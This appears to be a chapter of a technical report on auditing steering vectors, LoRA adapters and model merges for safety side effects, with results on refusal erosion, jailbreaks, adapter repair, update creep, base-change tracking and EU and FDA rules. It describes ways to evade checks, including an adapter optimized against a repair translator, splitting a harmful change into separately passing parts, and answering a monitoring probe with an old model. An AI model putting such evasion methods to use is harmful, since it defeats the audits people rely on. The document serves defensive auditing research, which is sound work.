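Refusal is only one of the behaviors that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, covered seven areas with 17 datasets: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgment. They steered three small chat models with five methods, one target at a time, and summarized the side effects as

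entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in all non-target scores).

If three other scores change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 8.2. Squaring the changes keeps a gain in one area from cancelling out a loss in another.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviors such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable. Many side effects depended on the combination of model, method and target. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Steering models to answer harmful questions made Llama much worse on explicit bias and everyday morality, but barely affected Qwen2.5 7B in either area.

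Siu and colleagues computed new vectors for each model, so both the base and the vectors changed between models, and the effects of the two can't be separated in their results. The results do show that side effects measured on one model poorly predict those on another.

Applying the vector only to relevant prompts often reduced the side effects while keeping the benefit. But when the researchers used this approach to stop Llama contradicting the text it had been given, the model became more biased and refused fewer requests.

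### Separating the cost from the benefit

None of this proves that the useful and harmful effects of a vector are inseparable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that much of the harm comes from one component of the vector, which a developer can remove. Their method, CAST, learns a direction u of length 1 and subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

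v* = v − (u·v)u.

This has the same form as removing the refusal direction, except that training chooses u. The training compares how the model behaves in three situations:

1. On harmful prompts, it penalizes the steered model for being less likely than the unsteered one to use words typical of refusals, such as "cannot".
2. On prompts that bring out the wanted trait, it limits the KL divergence between the outputs with v* and those with the original v.
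3. On harmless prompts, it limits any increase in the probability of refusal words.

The algorithm tries to make the first penalty as small as possible without breaking the other two limits. When the current u breaks a limit, the algorithm gives that limit more weight, then reduces the weight once u is back within the limit. The base and its weights stay the same throughout.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven conditions (the plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

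| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk on Llama and reduced risk on the Qwen models by more than the amount added. On Llama, the risk for the worst combination of trait and jailbreak fell from 51.2% to 8.3%. The improvement also held for three kinds of jailbreak absent from training, so u probably does not just fit the training prompts.

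The cleaned vectors kept most or all of the wanted effect, producing 105% of the original change in behavior on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary harmless requests, but on harmless requests that sound dangerous they rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector.

These results are strong evidence that steering doesn't always reduce safety. But Li and Kasneci separate a vector's harm from its benefit on a given base, and they find the direction u by running the vector on that base. An auditor of residuals needs to judge the residual separately from the base. Since Li and Kasneci learned directions for each model separately, their experiment doesn't show whether a direction learned on base A would also remove the harm from the same vector on base B.

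The cleaned vectors still affect safety. Under most kinds of jailbreak, both adding and subtracting one made Qwen2.5 7B safer than it was without steering. A vector with no remaining connection to refusals would have left the jailbreak success rate unchanged. For corrigibility on Llama, training without the limit on false refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless requests 13 points above the unsteered model's, and training without either limit raised it 50 points. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the useful effect and with appropriate refusals.

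### Adapters that leave a model without refusals

Adapters raise the same problem, because people often train them on medical, legal or financial text that contains no examples of refusing. Such training can weaken or erase refusals, as in one of Egler and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning jobs, but doesn't always. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tried harmless data and found the loss of safety "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters", so it added unsafe examples for its main experiments.

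*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across seven base models, models with domain adapters answered 69.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. But all seven bases were pretrained models without chat training, so the adapters had no refusal behavior to remove. An auditor who ran such a system with and without the adapter might find almost no added risk, even though the system with the adapter answered most harmful requests.

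In a smaller comparison, domain adapters on instruction-tuned bases gave a rate of 54.1%. That is high for a chat model, but the comparison doesn't include the same models without adapters, so it can't show how much the adapters contributed. The rate for pretrained bases in the same comparison was 71.4%, but the adapters were different too, so the difference doesn't establish an interaction between base and adapter.

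### Repairing an adapter

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' method, CSULoRA, repairs a trained adapter without further training. It uses another residual as a guide, namely the weight difference V between a chat model and its pretrained version. The assumption is that the main directions of V have to do with safety. The method splits the adapter's change ΔW into a part whose inputs and outputs both lie in those directions, which it keeps, and three parts that lie partly or wholly outside, which it shrinks. If E is the squared size of one of these three parts, the method multiplies that part by

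1 / (1 + λ), with λ = E / (E_inside + 0.05 · E_total).

Suppose the inside part has a squared size of 10 and the three outside parts have squared sizes of 20, 20 and 50. The denominator in λ is then 10 + 5 = 15. The method keeps 43% of each of the two smaller outside parts and 23% of the largest, so it shrinks an outside part more when that part makes up more of the change.

In the main test, 5% of the adapter's 20,000 training examples were unsafe. The adapter raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.7% to 60.6% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% on Gemma 3 4B. After the repair, the rates were 1.7% and 1.4%. The adapter was meant to teach the models to follow detailed instructions, and on a test of that skill after the repair, Llama kept about 60% of its gain and Gemma improved slightly further. The safety score came from searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, which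 doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful.

CSULoRA was much less effective when Arazzi and colleagues compared it with their own method. On adapters from eight professional fields, it lowered compliance only from 54.1% to 43.6%. These adapters had not been trained on a batch of explicitly unsafe examples, which may explain part of the difference.

For each field, Arazzi and colleagues trained one adapter on professional data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. They subtracted the first from the second to get the correction that would make the first adapter safe. These corrections had an average cosine of only 0.028 between fields, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its own safe version. The correction for a medical adapter is therefore almost unrelated to the correction for a legal one, which is another reason a fixed set of directions will fit many adapters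 poorly.

Their alternative, neural weight translation, trains a network on such pairs of adapters. Given a new adapter, the network predicts what its safe version would look like. It combines a cautious translator, which preserves professional knowledge but leaves more harmful answers, with an aggressive one that does the reverse, and a small additional network decides how to mix them for each matrix:

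repaired matrix = (1 − g) · cautious + g · aggressive.

On the seven pretrained bases, the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 70% to 13%. The repaired models lost 3.7 points of accuracy on questions from their fields. Leaving a whole field out of training raised the rate of harmful answers by only 0.7 to 6.7 points on one of the safety graders, so at least some of what the network learned carries over to new fields.

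The repair worked less well on adapters made by other people. On 14 that the researchers downloaded from a public site, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve of the 14 improved, by very different amounts. The method also offers little protection against someone who prepares for it. An adapter that the researchers had optimized against the translator still answered 85.0% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version of the same adapter.

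Neural weight translation repairs an adapter by reading only the adapter's weights, but it is consistent with the claim that nobody can judge a residual without its base. Arazzi and colleagues have to train a separate translator for every base model, so the translator contains the information about the base. A translator made for Llama gives no information about the same adapter file on another base. What the repairs have in common also appears only when the adapter runs. The corrections to the weights were nearly unrelated, but repairing an adapter moved the base's activations on harmful prompts along a single refusal direction, and moved them much less on harmless ones.

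### Four checks to run

The simplest check is to run the same prompts with the residual on and off. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and tasks the residual is supposed to improve. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever a developer changes a steering vector, its strength or the layers where it acts.

Next, the auditor can scale the residual and measure failures at several strengths, because extrapolating from a low strength is unsafe. Under one kind of jailbreak, Li and Kasneci's original vectors raised the success rate on Llama by 0.8 points at half strength and by 14.3 points at full strength. Linear extrapolation from half strength would have predicted an increase of only 1.6 points. Subtracting the vectors raised the success rate by 12.7 points, so the auditor should also test negative strengths if users will be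 able to choose them. Failures can also fall again at high strengths because the model has stopped making sense.

A good choice for the second base is another chat model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the first. A pretrained model is a poor choice for testing whether the residual weakens refusals, because it has few or no refusals to weaken.

The last check replaces the residual with a random one of equal size. For a steering vector, the auditor can use a random vector of the same length. For an adapter, the auditor can keep the singular values of each BA and choose new directions at random, which preserves its size and rank. Random residuals vary in their effects, so the check needs more than one. If the real residual is no different from 19 random ones, it has a one in 20 chance of causing more failures than all of them.

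The table shows how the results might combine when the residual adds 4.0 points of failures on base A.

| Added on base B | Added on A by random residuals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | The harm needs both this residual and something particular to A |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | The residual is harmful on both bases, or they share a specific weakness |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | A is fragile, and almost any change of this size would damage it |
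| 3.9 | 3.8 | A is fragile, and B probably is too |

For the cases in the last two rows, training a different residual of the same size is unlikely to help. The developer would do better to use a smaller residual or make the base's refusals more robust, then run the checks again.

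## Updates, stacked adapters and when to audit the whole again

The tests so far cover one residual on one base. But a product may receive dozens of updates over several years, and customers may attach their own adapters, so an auditor also has to decide how long an earlier approval stays valid.

### How accepted changes add up

Suppose a developer accepts an update only if it no more than doubles the probability of any action, which is a likelihood-ratio cap of 2. Ten such updates can multiply a probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An action with a probability of one in a million in the first version could reach about one in a thousand, even though every update met the cap. A second cap, on the ratio between each new version and the first, prevents this. If that cap is 10, the action's probability can't exceed one in 100,000, however many updates follow.

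Failure counts can creep up in the same way. Suppose the first version fails on 2 of 20,000 test prompts and each update adds 2 failures. The first two versions differ by 2 failures with a standard error of √(2 + 4), or 2.4, so the auditor can't tell the increase from chance. After ten updates there are 22 failures. The increase of 20 over the first version is about four times its standard error of 4.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor can make this comparison only if the developer keeps the first version in working order.

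Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, simulated it for a program that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program catches) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 5 points, and at least one of them rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Every update is acceptable by this definition, yet each pair lowers both scores by 1.25 points, so 20 updates would lower both by 12.5. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let the program decline.

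In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing them only with the first version worked about as badly as approving everything, because a model that has lost most of its gains can still beat the original. Comparing with the last approved version worked best in this simulation.

An auditor who uses both references catches more, but a slow decline that starts from an improved model would pass both tests until the model was nearly back at its original level. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend policies that require a new version to be acceptable against every previously approved version. These policies controlled bio-creep without greatly slowing the approval of good updates. They also limit the errors that build up over many tests. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of approving a bad update,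 the chance of at least one bad approval is 64%.

The method works best when the patient population stays roughly constant, and the simulations track only two scores. A chat model has many more behaviors that can decline, some of them suddenly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within five training steps. The order of updates can also matter, so approving two updates in one order doesn't approve them in the other. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a study of two-step training in which safety suffered more when the ordinary task came after the safety training than before it.

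### Adapters that pass alone and fail together

When someone attaches two adapters to the same model, the weight changes add up exactly, but their effects on behavior may not. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above zero, and a harmful request scores 3 on the base model. An adapter for legal writing lowers the score by 2, and so does an adapter for a casual tone. With either adapter alone, the score is 1 and the model still refuses, so testing them separately would find no added failures. With both attached, the score is −1 and the model complies.

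Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 adapters can form 190 pairs and more than a million sets. The weighting also matters. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) combined a safety adapter with a task adapter that gave harmful answers 44.2% of the time. At four weightings, the combined rate was 44.0%, 40.0%, 32.9% and 2.0%. An auditor approving this pair would have to specify the weighting.

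Combining models is often harmless. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) merged pairs of ordinary models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families as a control, and the merged models' harmfulness scores were similar to those of the source models or slightly lower. However, someone can deliberately split a harmful change into parts that each pass an audit when checked separately.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested 120 merged models. Each combined one of three chat models with a single addition, either a math skill or a weight difference that removes refusals. They used four merging methods and five strengths. With the math skill, compliance with 400 harmful requests fell from 20% to as little as 9% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 17% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this apparent safety gain came from the way the graders scored copyright requests. Mistral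 7B already complied with 48% of the requests, and either addition raised this to between 51% and 65%.

They then repeated part of the test with an automated search for jailbreaks. The table gives compliance on 50 requests.

| Base | Alone, plain requests | Alone, attacked | With math skill, plain requests | With math skill, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 48% | 10% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
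| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 64% | 54% |

Each figure is based on 50 requests, so its margin of error is roughly 10 to 14 points. A second attack tried six public jailbreak templates and showed a clearer difference between the first two models. With the math skill, it succeeded 66% to 76% of the time on Qwen and 22% to 24% on Llama. Gemma 2 9B with a math skill complied with only 2% of plain requests, but the templates succeeded 60% of the time. They succeeded 64% of the time on Gemma without the skill, so an auditor who looked only for risk added by the skill would have found none.

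Ma and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the weights. They found the directions in which a chat model differs from a copy with its refusals removed, and measured how much of each weight change lay along them. The share was 99% for the change that removes refusals and about 0.1% for math and code. But it was also 0.1% for another uncensored model, made by ordinary fine-tuning, and merging that model into Qwen raised compliance from 20% to 47%. A screen based on these directions would have let both that model and the math skill through.

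Developers can design adapters to combine more safely. *Palette* (2026) trains each adapter to leave the base's activations nearly unchanged outside its own subject, so several can be added together with little interference. Ordinary LoRA training has no such requirement. Even when the adapters are well designed, an auditor should test the finished combination. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends adversarial tests of merged models, because combining their parameters may create new weaknesses.

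### Detecting a changed base

An adapter's test results apply only to the base the auditor tested it with. An auditor with the weight files can check that they still match the approved copy. Outsiders who can only query a company's model need another method, since the company could change the model without changing its name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token of output. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request together with other people's. The researchers therefore average several samples and compute

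S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|.

If two tokens have mean log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0 in the earlier samples and −0.6 and −1.7 in the later ones, S is (0.1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.2. To test whether this is more than noise, they pool the earlier and later samples, split them at random many times, and count how often S is at least 0.2.

To test the method, they built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. It alters the model by full fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights or removing some weights, each at strengths from tiny to large. Fine-tuning, for example, uses from one to 512 training examples. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which produced 290 altered versions. The table gives the AUC and the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

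| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing sampled answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage over the algebra test is the lower price. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but all three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA training. On the smallest model, one step of LoRA training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attached a lightly trained adapter.

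Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would give about 440 false alarms a year per endpoint, so they flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change.

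The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so an alarm should prompt a closer look. It also works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to model APIs, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. A provider could also recognize the one-letter query and answer it with the old model.

### Two official rules for modified versions

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model, and it expects few current modifications to reach this threshold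 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who crosses it has duties only for the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

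The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and Commission enforcement began a year later, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. An amendment to the Act has applied since July 2026, but the one-third criterion comes from the guidelines. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on scope to July 18, 2026, a year after the originals. That date could be a misprint or reflect a revision.

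The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical devices differently. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA approves the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application. The base device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

Manufacturers often get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law also requires them to use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorized, not one later changed under a plan. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which each device is slightly worse than the one before. The FDA has also worked with Feng on safe ways to update medical software, in a project that began in December 2020.

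FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA Group, a consultancy, explains that this assessment should compare the unmodified device with versions that each include one change, then discuss the cumulative effect of all the changes. That would help catch both creep and interactions between changes.

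The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject during the 2027 fiscal year.

### Compute or intended change

A compute threshold is a poor trigger for a safety audit, though it may be a reasonable way to decide which developers must file paperwork. The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the compute before training and a regulator can check it without running the model.

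Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train on another 5 trillion to reach a third of the original compute. A hundred examples of 500 tokens each total 50,000 tokens, a hundred-millionth of that threshold. Yet *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that in one condition, 83% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after full fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples. Choosing examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training only reduced this to 54.2%. Counting trained parameters would be no better, because TinyLoRA substantially improved math scores by training only 13 parameters.

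A threshold on intended change works better here if the plan also tests what should stay the same. Under a plan that tested only for the intended improvement in instruction-following, the model trained on 100 examples might have passed. It would have failed if the plan had also required refusals to stay within a set margin. Medical devices suit such plans because they have a stated use and measurable results, such as sensitivity. The developer of a general chat model would have to list the behaviors that should not change, and the list will leave some out.

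### Triggers for a full audit

In a full audit, the auditor tests the complete system against a fixed standard and gives no credit for earlier approvals. Any of the following is a good reason to run one:

- **A new version does worse than an early approved version by more than the agreed margin**, even if it passes against the latest one. Small losses may have added up.
- **The base changes**, or tracking shows a jump that the provider can't explain. The earlier tests may concern a different model.
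- **Someone combines adapters or changes their weighting in an untested way.** The same two adapters gave harmful answers 2% of the time at one weighting and 44% at another.
- **A new attack succeeds against the base.** Systems built on it may have the same weakness, as Gemma with the math skill did.
- **An update goes beyond its written plan or changes something the plan said would stay the same**, however little training it took. A hundred harmless examples can be enough to undo refusals.
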